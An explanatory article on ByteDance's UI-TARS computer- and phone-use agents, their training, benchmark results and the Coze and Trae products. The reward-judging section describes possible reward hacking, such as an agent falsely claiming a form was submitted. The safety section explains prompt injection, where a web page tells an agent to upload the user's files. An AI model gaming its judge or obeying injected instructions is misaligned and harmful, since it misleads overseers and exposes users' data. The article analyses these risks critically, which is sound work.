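# ByteDance's AI Agents for Computers and Phones: UI-TARS, Doubao, Coze and Trae

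## The first UI-TARS models, January to April 2025

ByteDance is the Chinese technology company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In 2023 it set up an AI research team called Seed and launched Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot for the Chinese market. ByteDance also sells Seed's models to developers under the Doubao brand. For example, the discussion page for one Seed model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, links to a Doubao product page for paid access.

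A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, by looking at the screen and clicking, tapping or typing. It can in principle use any program a person can, including the many that other software can't control in any other way. Older automation tools usually needed direct access to the underlying system, and they followed fixed rules that a person had to rewrite whenever the workflow changed.

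By 2024 most researchers were building "agent frameworks" instead, which connect a general model to separate tools. To search for a flight, for example, a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o might decide to press the search button. A second model, trained only to find things on screens, turns "the search button" into coordinates. A script performs the click, and another module stores what has happened so far. Many frameworks give the main model a text description of the page, such as its HTML code, instead of a screenshot or alongside it.

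Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, argued that agents should not be built this way, because developers have to rewrite the prompts and connecting code whenever an interface changes, one faulty module can make the whole system fail, and the underlying model learns nothing from the tasks it performs. The team, from Seed and Tsinghua University, proposed a native agent model, a single trained model that reads the screen, reasons and chooses the action. They named it after a robot in the film *Interstellar*. Anthropic's Claude already had a computer-use mode of this kind, but the paper added a detailed training recipe and a set of models that anyone could download.

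### Screenshot, thought, action

At each step UI-TARS receives the user's instruction, the history of the attempt and a fresh screenshot. It writes a short thought in ordinary language and then a single action. Software on the device carries out the action, the screen changes, and a new screenshot starts the next step. The full record of one attempt, its trajectory, is the instruction $q$ followed by one triple $z_i$ for each of the $n$ steps:

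$$q, z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n \quad \text{where} \quad z_i = (o_i, t_i, a_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the screenshot (the observation) at step $i$, $t_i$ the thought and $a_i$ the action.

UI-TARS can process about 32,000 tokens at a time, tokens being the small units into which a model divides text and images. Screenshots use many tokens, so UI-TARS keeps only the last five, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions as text. If a price appears on the second screen and the model needs it on the tenth, that screenshot is no longer available, and the model can use the price only if it included it in the text.

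The model chooses its actions from one list for both computers and phones. A mouse click and a finger tap count as the same action, so that what the model learns on one device can carry over to the other.

| Device | Actions |
|---|---|
| All | Click, Drag, Scroll, Type, Wait, Finished, CallUser |
| Desktop only | Hotkey, LeftDouble (double-click), RightSingle (right-click) |
| Mobile only | LongPress, PressBack, PressHome, PressEnter |

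Two of these actions end the run. Finished marks the task as complete, and CallUser hands control back to the person, for instance to log in or pass an identity check. The model predicts CallUser like any other action, so when it hands over control depends on what it has learned, not on a rule in the action list.

### Finding the button

Grounding means finding the exact coordinates of the element that an instruction refers to, which a model needs in order to click on it. Seed's researchers collected screenshots of websites, apps and operating systems, and used parsing tools to extract the box around each element. They averaged the corners of each box to get its centre, then divided the centre's coordinates by the dimensions of the screen.

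For example, a "Submit" button with corners at (1700, 40) and (1860, 80) on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen has its centre at (1780, 60). As fractions of the screen's width and height, that is 1780/1920 and 60/1080, or about (0.927, 0.056). In training, the model receives the screenshot and a description such as "red button in the top-right corner labeled Submit", and has to produce those two fractions. The same fractions locate the button on a 2560 by 1440 screen with the same layout, at roughly (2373, 80).

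Software can extract examples of this sort in bulk. Public datasets alone supplied about 18 million labelled elements, most of them from web pages. Precision is difficult because a 10-by-10-pixel icon is only about half a percent of the width of a 1920-by-1080 screen, and a small error makes the click land on something else.

On ScreenSpot Pro, a grounding benchmark built from high-resolution screenshots of professional desktop software, the largest UI-TARS model located 38.1% of targets, against 17.1% for Claude's computer-use mode. It located 50.9% of elements with text on them but only 17.5% of icons. Although it beat everything else in the comparison, an agent that misses more than four in five icons is still a long way from using professional software well.

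### Training on tutorials, recordings and its own attempts

Seed built UI-TARS from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued training it on about 50 billion tokens. UI-TARS came in three sizes, with roughly 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Part of the training data taught the model to describe individual interface elements, caption whole screens, answer questions about them, and work out what had changed between two screenshots. In one example from the paper, a file-preview window in design software switches from showing a yellow clip to showing a silver handle, and the model has to infer that the user selected a different file.

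Another part consisted of about 6 million illustrated tutorials, such as those showing how to change a setting. The researchers extracted them from two large public collections of web pages, first with a small classifier and then with a language model that removed false matches. The tutorials averaged 510 tokens of text and 3.3 images.

Recordings of people performing tasks were much scarcer. The public datasets held about 145,000 recorded tasks on phones and 6,400 on the web, but none on desktop computers, so Seed paid annotators to carry out tasks on PCs while a tool logged every action. Those recordings averaged 14.9 steps. The paper does not give the number of recordings.

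A recording shows what somebody clicked but not why, so the researchers added the thoughts afterwards, in two ways. In the first, they gave a vision-language model the history and the correct next action, and it wrote a thought leading up to that action. Qin and colleagues noticed that a model given the answer tends to justify it rather than reason towards it. In the second, an early version of UI-TARS proposed several thoughts and actions without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept a thought only if its action matched the recorded one. This is a better test, though bad reasoning can still lead to the right action by luck.

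The last source was the model's own behaviour. Seed ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers running on servers), gave it tasks and saved the trajectories. Simple rules filtered out trajectories with obvious faults, such as repeated clicks that changed nothing, and vision-language models scored the rest. Human reviewers checked some of the remaining trajectories, found the step where each one went wrong and kept only the part before it. The researchers then trained the model on the filtered data and used the improved model to produce the next batch. The paper refers to "minimal human intervention", but this seems to understate the role of annotators, who did much of the reviewing, correcting and task-writing.

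### Learning from mistakes

A model trained only on recordings of people doing everything right has no examples of what to do after an error, and in practice it may keep clicking a button that does nothing. Qin and colleagues therefore had annotators go through the model's failed attempts and write two kinds of correction.

In the paper's example, a task requires the model to bookmark a web page, but it clicks the close button by mistake. The annotator writes two corrections. The first teaches the model to avoid the error by replacing the mistaken step with the right thought and action, which is to click the bookmark button. The second teaches the model to recover. It starts after the page has closed, and the model acknowledges the mistake, reopens the page and tries the bookmark button again.

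Each correction gives a pair of actions for the same situation, one bad and one good. The researchers used these pairs in two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, used only the good actions, so the model got no information about what was wrong with the action it first chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used both, making the good action more likely and the bad one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning, the more cumbersome method in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to a score for the result.

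The derivation starts from a reward $r(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A standard model of paired comparisons turns the two rewards into the probability that the corrected action $a'$ is better than the original action $a$:

$$P(a' \succ a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a')}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,a')}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a') - r(s,a)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO's trick is that nobody needs to build a separate reward model. The reward can be read off from how far the model has moved from its starting point, and training minimises this loss:

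$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a' \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to an action, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability the frozen SFT model assigns to it, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may differ.

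As a made-up example, let $\beta$ be 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then moves the first log-ratio to +1 and the second to −1, making the corrected action about 2.7 times as likely as before and the mistaken one about 0.37 times as likely. The term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (1 - (-1)) = 0.2$, and the loss falls to about 0.598. With $\beta$ at 1, the same shift would cut the loss to about 0.127, with little further reduction possible. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

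### How well it worked

The paper's main claims rest on two benchmarks in which the agent works on a live system and a program checks whether it completed the task. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks on real desktop operating systems. Most run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and each comes with an instruction and a hand-written scoring script, as *AgentStore* (2024) describes. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the phone equivalent, with 116 tasks in 20 apps on an Android emulator. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), it fills in names, phone numbers and dates at random so that an agent cannot memorise the answers, and it judges success by inspecting the device's internal state. The same paper notes that only those details vary and the look of the apps stays fixed. When AndroidWorld appeared, its creators' best agent completed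 30.6% of the tasks.

Qin and colleagues reported these scores, in percent. A step is one action, and a higher step limit gives the agent more room to recover from errors.

| System | OSWorld, 15 steps | OSWorld, 50 steps | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 5.0 | – | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o with Aria-UI (a framework) | 15.2 | – | 44.8 |
| Claude computer use | 14.9 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| UI-TARS-7B, SFT | 17.7 | – | 33.0 |
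| UI-TARS-7B, DPO | 18.7 | – | – |
| UI-TARS-72B, SFT | 18.8 | – | 46.6 |
| UI-TARS-72B, DPO | 22.7 | 24.6 | – |

UI-TARS came first on both OSWorld and AndroidWorld, but by less than the paper's abstract implies. On OSWorld its best score was 24.6 against Claude's 22.0, a lead of about ten tasks out of 369. On AndroidWorld it scored 46.6, which the abstract compares with GPT-4o's 34.5. But GPT-4o combined with Aria-UI, a separate model for finding screen elements, scored 44.8, only two tasks out of 116 behind. So on phones, combining separate models, the approach the paper criticises, worked nearly as well as using a single native model. The case for the single model was much stronger on the desktop, where the best framework in the paper's comparison scored only 17.0.

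DPO raised the large model's 15-step OSWorld score from 18.8 to 22.7, but the 7B model gained only one point. Qin and colleagues conclude that learning from bad actions helps. They are probably right, but they reported DPO results on only one of their benchmarks, and two comparisons are weak evidence.

OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which an agent should declare infeasible. The researchers counted a UI-TARS run as such a declaration whenever the model called the user or never announced that it had finished. An agent that merely ran out of steps on an impossible task would therefore get the point, while one that completed a possible task without announcing it would not. It is unclear how much this affected the total scores.

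The team also tested whether writing out thoughts helped the model. They trained the 7B model to act both with and without thoughts and used the prompt to switch between the two. On three benchmarks that had related examples in the training data, the model did slightly worse with thoughts when it had a single attempt at each step. Qin and colleagues suggest that its reasoning sometimes led to errors, such as referring to an object that was not on the screen. When they sampled 16 or 64 answers per step and counted the best, the model did better with thoughts. This result has limited practical use, because an agent on someone's phone has no answer key to identify the best sample.

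On AndroidWorld, which had no counterpart in the training data, thoughts clearly helped even on a single attempt. The paper interprets this as evidence that reasoning matters most in unfamiliar situations. The result fits that interpretation, but AndroidWorld also required whole tasks on a live device, while the other three benchmarks scored individual steps against recordings. Part of the benefit may come from helping the model keep track of a long task, since its thoughts are its only lasting notes.

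### UI-TARS-1.5

ByteDance Seed (2025) announced the next version, UI-TARS-1.5, on 17 April, three months after the paper. The main change in method was reinforcement learning, which the team said improved the model's reasoning before each action. Reinforcement learning later became central to UI-TARS-2, and Seed called version 1.5 a preview of that model. Accuracy on ScreenSpot Pro rose from 38.1% to 61.6%, compared with 27.7% for Claude and 23.4% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent.

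The gains on whole tasks were as large. In notes accompanying the code, ByteDance reported that UI-TARS-1.5 scored 42.5% on OSWorld, ahead of 36.4% for OpenAI's agent and 28% for Claude 3.7, and 64.2% on AndroidWorld. The OSWorld run allowed 100 steps, twice the January limit, so some of the improvement over 24.6% may come from the extra steps. Seed claimed the best results on seven standard benchmarks in its announcement, but ByteDance's table supports only six. On the seventh, a web browsing test called WebVoyager, OpenAI's agent scored 87 and UI-TARS-1.5 scored 84.8.

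Seed also tested the model on games because it considered them to require common sense and planning more than specialist knowledge. The model scored 100 on 13 of 14 browser games and 0 on the other. Scores are relative to the highest score, so 100 doesn't necessarily mean the model finished the game. The Minecraft tests were more informative because the team ran the model with and without thoughts. Across 200 tasks of finding and breaking a particular block, the model succeeded 42% of the time with thoughts and 35% without. Across 100 tasks of hunting creatures, it succeeded 31% of the time with thoughts and 25% without. This is consistent with the AndroidWorld finding that reasoning helps in long, live tasks.

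ByteDance acknowledged that UI-TARS-1.5 could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and that people might use it for unauthorised access. It said safety evaluations were under way. It also said the model could misidentify elements on the screen and act on the error.

ByteDance gave researchers less access to UI-TARS-1.5 than to the January models. In January Seed had published all the model weights (the files that contain a trained model). ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* model card links to five sets, including the 72B DPO model behind the best OSWorld score. ByteDance also offered UI-TARS-desktop, a program for running the agent on one's own computer. In April it released only a 7B version of UI-TARS-1.5, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence according to Voxel51's *ByteDance-Seed/UI-TARS-1.5-7B* documentation. Researchers who wanted the top model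 had to write to the company for early access.

The public version did well for its size, scoring 27.5% on OSWorld, more than the January model with ten times as many parameters. But the headline OSWorld score of 42.5% came from a model that ByteDance did not release. That model also scored higher on ScreenSpot Pro, with 61.6% compared to 49.6% for the public version.

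## UI-TARS-2 and its successors, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, five months after UI-TARS-1.5, ByteDance Seed published the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. It describes a model that still begins by imitating people but is then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL).

The team gave several reasons why imitation was no longer enough. Public recordings of people using computers were running out, and few covered Chinese-language apps. Most showed the clicks but not the reasoning behind them, and models trained on them tended to copy only the clicks. A more basic problem was that a recording shows only the screens a person reached, while a model makes its own mistakes and ends up on screens that no recording covers. Seed had previously paid annotators to correct failed attempts, but those corrections came only after the task had gone wrong.

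Seed still needed human examples to start from, but it changed how it collected them. For the January models, researchers had added thoughts to the recordings afterwards. A pilot study of that approach convinced the UI-TARS-2 team that reconstructing what an annotator had been thinking was nearly impossible, which casts some doubt on the January data. Annotators now installed a recording tool on their own computers and spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Speech recognition transcribed the audio, and a language model cleaned up the transcripts. Expert annotators demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error.

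The team also had annotators supervise the model live. At each step, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 proposed thoughts and actions, and the annotator either accepted one or wrote a better one. The corrections therefore covered situations the current model got into.

### Somewhere to practise

Seed trained UI-TARS-2 with reinforcement learning on several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The agent could still click and type, but it could also run terminal commands and call external tools, an extension the team named GUI-SDK. The browser and the terminal shared one file system, so the agent could download a file by clicking a link and then process it with a command. This was a sensible move away from doing everything through the screen, which is impractical for tasks such as renaming 200 files.

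UI-TARS-2 started from ByteDance's own Seed1.6 model, while the original UI-TARS started from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. It has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. It keeps its most recent steps in full and summarizes older ones.

The team describes three kinds of practice task:

- **Browsing questions.** Software took facts about a subject from sources such as Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and made the rest vaguer. One question describes a band through its founders' home towns and changes of line-up, and asks which record label signed it. The agent had to find the answer by reading screenshots, without a search API.
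- **General web tasks.** Vision-language models examined 690 websites, identified what each was for and wrote tasks to match. The team excluded sites that require a login, which presumably removed most email, banking and shopping accounts.
- **Browser games.** Some were existing games and others came from a language model. A short script read the score directly from each game.

Training ran in a cycle of continual pre-training (broad learning from a large mix of material), SFT and RL. After RL, the model produced new trajectories, and a check marked each one as good or not. Good trajectories joined the SFT examples for the next round, while weaker ones went into continual pre-training. A failed attempt to change a setting still contains information about what the menus do, even if the model shouldn't imitate it closely. As the model improved, more of its attempts passed the check, which gave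 the next round better examples.

### How PPO assigns credit

An agent may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and the training algorithm has to work out which of them helped. UI-TARS-2 uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Alongside the agent, PPO trains a value model, which estimates at each point how well the attempt is likely to end. If things turn out better than the value model expected, PPO makes the agent's choices more likely, and if they turn out worse, less likely. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. PPO maximises

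$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability before the update. The clip function stops one lucky or unlucky attempt from changing the model too much.

Take a made-up example in which a token has a probability of 10%, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.3. Raising the probability above 13% does not improve PPO's objective when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 8% when the advantage is negative. Seed made $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ larger than $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ so that the probability of unlikely actions could rise further, without ruling out other actions too early.

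The advantage itself depends on a setting called $\lambda$. In the standard method (with no discount for later rewards), it is a weighted sum of surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $\delta$ is any reward received there plus the change in the value model's estimate. With a low $\lambda$, a token gets credit or blame mostly for what happens right after it. With $\lambda$ close to 1, much later events count as well, which makes the credit or blame noisier but less dependent on the value model being right.

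No single value suits both short and long attempts, so Seed made $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the sequence:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

The formula gives $\lambda = 0.80$ for 100 tokens and $0.98$ for 1,000. It makes the weights, $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$, add up to exactly $0.05\,l$. In effect, each token's credit depends on roughly the next 5% of the sequence, or 5 tokens in the short case and 50 in the long one. If Seed had kept $\lambda$ at 0.80 for the long sequence, a surprise 100 tokens later would have had a weight of about two ten-billionths, compared with about 13% at 0.98.

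All this relies on a decent value model, but in Seed's early experiments the model's estimates often fell when the actual rewards rose. The team fixed this by first training the value model on attempts by an agent that stayed fixed, until the estimates settled. They also tried GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO that compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a value model, but PPO earned higher and steadier rewards.

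### Averaging the specialists

Training one model on websites, games and terminal commands all at once proved unstable and expensive, so Seed trained a separate specialist for each domain and then averaged their weights:

$$\theta^{\text{merge}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1, \quad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

If a parameter is 0.40 in the browsing specialist and 0.60 in the games specialist, and the two are weighted equally, its value in the merged model is 0.50. Averaging two unrelated networks this way would produce nonsense, but it can work here because the specialists all started from the same SFT model and did not move far apart, so averaging their parameters also tends to produce a good model.

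The team says the merged model performs almost as well in each domain as the best specialist, but the results tables don't compare it with the specialists it came from. If the claim is correct, merging is a very efficient way to combine their skills, since averaging takes almost no compute.

The team also trained one model on the same information-seeking tasks using either screen actions alone or screen actions plus GUI-SDK. Although this model was trained on only half as much data for each toolset, it did better on screen-only tasks than a model trained only with screen actions. Joint training therefore seems to transfer skills more directly than averaging model weights, but it takes more computation.

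### Marking its own work

RL depends on accurate scoring. For games, a script could read the result. For browsing questions, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The general web tasks had neither a script nor a reference answer, so Seed used UI-TARS-2 itself as an outcome reward model, which scores whether a finished trajectory completed the task. It received the full text history and the last five screenshots.

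The obvious danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. For example, an agent might learn to confidently claim that it had submitted a form that was still open. The judge might not catch this, because it has only the agent's own account of anything that happened more than five screenshots ago. The judge is also a version of the same model, so it may misread a screen in the same way the agent did.

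To measure the judge's accuracy, the team had people label 300 trajectories and compared the results. UI-TARS-2 achieved an F1 score of 83.8, with a relatively high rate of false positives, meaning failures that it marked as successes. F1 combines precision $P$ (how many of the attempts it passed had really succeeded) with recall $R$ (how many of the real successes it passed):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

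The team did not report precision and recall separately. A precision of 75% and a recall of 95%, for example, would give an F1 score of 83.8, and a quarter of the rewarded attempts would then have been failures.

Seed's researchers nevertheless saw no substantial signs of reward hacking. Rewards and benchmark scores rose together during training, and they found nothing alarming when they inspected rewards by hand. They suggest that an agent is easier to judge than an essay because it is fairly clear whether a task is complete. They also argue that the false positives do more good than harm, because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, which are rewarded along with the mistakes.

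The benchmark scores are the strongest of this evidence because OSWorld and AndroidWorld use separate programs to check the state of the machine. An agent that had mainly learned to exploit its own judge's errors should not have improved on them. But the scores only show that training helped overall. The agent could have become better at most tasks while also picking up a few bad habits that its judge fails to penalize, and further training would reinforce those habits.

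The other evidence is weaker. The team did not report how many rewards they inspected or how they chose them. The F1 score comes from one fixed set of trajectories, but an agent changes during training and may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The team could have learned more by having people re-mark fresh samples at several points during training to see whether false positives became more common. The argument about correct intermediate steps is plausible, but testing it would require a second training run with a more accurate judge.

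### What reinforcement learning added

UI-TARS-2 beat its predecessor on every GUI benchmark in the team's comparison. WindowsAgentArena has over 150 tasks on Windows, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. All scores are percentages.

| System | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena | AndroidWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI CUA-o3 | 42.9 | – | 52.5 | 71.0 |
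| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 64.2 | 75.8 |
| UI-TARS-2 before RL | 43.0 | – | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| UI-TARS-2 after RL | 47.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 88.2 |

The written summary of these gains mixes relative gains with percentage points. It reports the rise on OSWorld from 43.0 to 47.5 as nearly 10.5%, which is the relative gain (the difference is 4.5 points). It reports the rise on AndroidWorld from 64.6 to 73.3 as over 8.7%, which is the difference in points (the relative gain is about 13.5%). Comparing the two printed figures would therefore wrongly suggest that OSWorld improved more.

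Most of the RL tasks took place in a browser, but RL accounted for a larger share of the improvement over UI-TARS-1.5 on other kinds of tasks. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, UI-TARS-2 was barely better than UI-TARS-1.5 before RL, which supplied nearly all of the improvement. On Online-Mind2Web, a browser benchmark, it was already 7.9 points ahead, and RL added another 4.5. The team treats this as evidence that the skills transfer to new settings, and it is fairly good evidence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model "before RL" had already learned from trajectories that earlier RL models produced.

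Direct commands greatly improved UI-TARS-2's results on research questions. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require several linked searches, it scored 7.0% in English using only the screen and 29.6% with GUI-SDK. On the Chinese version, its score rose from 32.1% to 50.5%.

On 15 browser games, UI-TARS-2 averaged 59.8 on a scale where a human player gets 100, up from 44.3 before RL. OpenAI's agent scored 24.7 and Claude 21.6, but the comparison favors UI-TARS-2 because it had trained on these games. Its scores ranged from 109 on Shapes to about 13 on Free-the-key, and on three of the games it got worse after RL. On a separate benchmark of six well-known games, which is a fairer test, UI-TARS-2 beat OpenAI's o3 at Candy Crush, came close at 2048, and did much worse at Tetris and Sokoban, which require planning further ahead.

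As training went on, the model's thoughts on GUI tasks became shorter. According to the team, once the model can predict the right click, it gains nothing by deliberating. In games, its thoughts grew longer whenever the difficulty increased, then shortened as it adapted. This fits the first UI-TARS paper's finding that reasoning helps most in unfamiliar situations.

Speed is a practical problem for agents of this kind. UI-TARS-2 took 4.0 seconds per step, or two minutes for a 30-step task. The team cut this to 2.5 seconds per step by storing the model's numbers less precisely, but its OSWorld score fell from 47.5 to 44.4. The team calls the trade-off favourable, and it may be, but the lost 3.1 points are more than two-thirds of what reinforcement learning had added on that benchmark.

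### From UI-TARS to the general Seed models

ByteDance also built computer use into its general-purpose models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes a single model that can search, write code and operate a GUI. Seed1.8 scored 61.9% on OSWorld, well above UI-TARS-2's 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher, at 62.9%, in the model card's own table, although the card claims "peak performance" on all four of its GUI benchmarks.

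Seed1.8 showed no such jump on phones and websites. It scored 70.7% on AndroidWorld and 85.9% on Online-Mind2Web, both slightly below UI-TARS-2, which is not included in the card's comparison. The AndroidWorld gap is only about three of 116 tasks, too small to mean much, but the general model had not clearly overtaken the specialised one. Seed1.8 got better at finding small targets. It located 64.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot Pro, and 73.1% when it could crop the screenshot to zoom in on one area, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 72.7%.

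Seed2.0 came out in February 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0* (2026). ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists GUI agents as one of five areas of agent evaluation, but its tables of agent results don't include OSWorld or AndroidWorld. The closest tests are in the "vision agent" group, where Seed2.0 Pro did well, scoring 49.0 on Minedojo-Verified, for example, against 23.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The card reports gaps with the best international models, especially with Claude in coding.

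Price may matter as much as benchmark scores, because a GUI agent has to read a new screenshot at every step and so uses many input tokens. Seed2.0 Pro cost $0.47 per million input tokens, compared with $1.75 for GPT-5.2 and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.5.

ByteDance released the next generation, Seed2.1, in June 2026. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) claims the highest score on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and calls the model "competitive" on OSWorld, which suggests that it did not come first there. The text gives no figure for either benchmark. Its one number for computer use is a 16% reduction in the average number of steps per task, achieved by using RL to teach the model to choose between screen actions and direct commands.

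The results table on Doubao's *Seed2.1* page compares the model with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it too omits OSWorld and MobileWorld. The closest available comparisons are tests of terminal use and office work:

| Benchmark | Seed2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 70.7 |
| Workspace Bench | 53.0 | 55.1 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
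| xDailyBench | 61.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 35.2 |

Seed2.1 Pro was close to all three American models at using a terminal. On office work, it trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these tests measures how well a model operates a screen. ByteDance upgraded Seed2.1 Pro in September, but version 2.2, planned for August, had not appeared by early December, according to TMTPost's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*.

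### Safety evaluations

A more capable agent can also do more damage, whether its user asks for something harmful or somebody else takes control of it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user. A web page might contain an instruction to upload the user's files, and the agent might treat it as part of the task. UI-TARS-2 reads whatever is on the screen and can also run terminal commands with GUI-SDK, so a successful injection could make it run harmful commands as well as click the wrong button.

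The training the team describes does little to discourage this. The reward depends mainly on whether the task succeeded, with occasional penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. An agent that completed its task but also leaked a file would lose no reward unless the judge counted the leak as a failure.

When ByteDance released UI-TARS-1.5 in April 2025, it said safety evaluations were under way. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* has no section on safety. The Seed1.8 card divides its evaluation into language, vision and agent abilities, and the Seed2.0 card adds scientific and economically valuable work. Neither has a category for harmful requests or prompt injection. The Seed2.1 announcement reports no safety results. ByteDance may well run such tests internally, but developers choosing a model can't learn from these evaluations how often it follows instructions on a malicious web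 page.

The Seed1.8 card mentions that the model can recognise when it needs the user's help during a phone task. This could prevent some serious mistakes, such as confirming a payment the user had not approved. However, the card's table of GUI results has no measure of how often the model stops when it should.

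## Coze, Trae and Doubao on the computer, 2023 to 2026

An agent's model only partly determines how much good or harm it can do on someone's computer. The product's developers also decide which files and accounts it can reach, where it sends the user's data, and which actions need approval. ByteDance has made these choices differently across its agent products, the first of which did not operate a screen.

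### Coze

ByteDance launched Coze, a website for building agents with little or no programming, in December 2023. A Chinese version, Kouzi (扣子), followed in February 2024. The builder picks a language model and writes its instructions, such as the agent's purpose and tone. Plugins connect the agent to outside services like email. A knowledge base holds the builder's documents, and for each question, Coze adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The builder can also draw a workflow, a chart of connected boxes that fixes the order of the agent's steps.

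Suppose a small firm wants an agent that reads incoming invoices and drafts replies. Its workflow might go like this:

1. An email plugin fetches a new message with an invoice attached.
2. The model extracts the supplier's name, the order number and the total, which is $1,240.
3. Another plugin looks up the order in the firm's spreadsheet and finds an agreed price of $1,140.
4. A simple condition compares the two amounts. If they match, the next step is an acknowledgement, and if not, a query.
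5. The model drafts a query about the extra $100, using the firm's payment terms from the knowledge base, and the email plugin saves it as a draft.

The model never decides what to do next. The first UI-TARS paper criticised this kind of assembly, which does need repairs whenever a connected service changes. But the fixed steps also limit the damage the agent can do. It can reach only the accounts the builder connected, and this workflow has no step that sends an email or pays a bill. A prompt injection hidden in an invoice could distort the draft, but an employee would still have to send it.

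In July 2025 ByteDance open-sourced Coze Studio, the part for building agents, and Coze Loop, the part for operating them. TMTPOST's *ByteDance Open-Sources AI Agent Development Platform “Coze”* (2025) reported that the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. A firm can therefore keep its documents and workflows on its own server instead of ByteDance's, but the text of each invoice still goes to the company that supplies the model unless the firm also runs the model itself. The project had about 21,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-2026. The latest release listed on DEV.co's *coze-studio* page was version 0.5.1, from February.

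Meanwhile, the hosted product moved away from workflows. In April 2025 ByteDance began testing Coze Space, where the user describes a whole task and the agent plans the steps. Coze 2.5, a 2026 version, gives higher-paying subscribers a cloud computer and a cloud phone on which agents can run software in the background. Agents can also register for their own email addresses.

Someone who assigned the invoice job this way would not need to draw a chart, but would lose the guarantee that the agent only writes drafts. Running the agent on a cloud computer protects the files on the user's own machine, but not an email account the user has logged into from the cloud computer.

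### Trae

Trae is a code editor that ByteDance adapted from Microsoft's free Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The international edition came out in January 2025 (新立场, *实测新版TRAE*, 2026). At first the developer wrote the code and the AI made suggestions. SOLO mode, which ByteDance added on 21 July 2025, lets the developer hand over a whole task to the AI.

For example, a developer might ask the agent to make an event sign-up form reject blank phone numbers. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and checks the result. If there is an error, it reads the message and tries again. UI-TARS follows a similar cycle, but this agent mostly observes text rather than screenshots. The agent can do far more than an editor that only suggests code, because terminal commands can delete files, install software or send data over the internet.

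With the user's permission, Trae can also read and change documents and tables in Feishu, the office suite that ByteDance sells abroad as Lark. In group chats, only the person who created Trae's office assistant can give it tasks.

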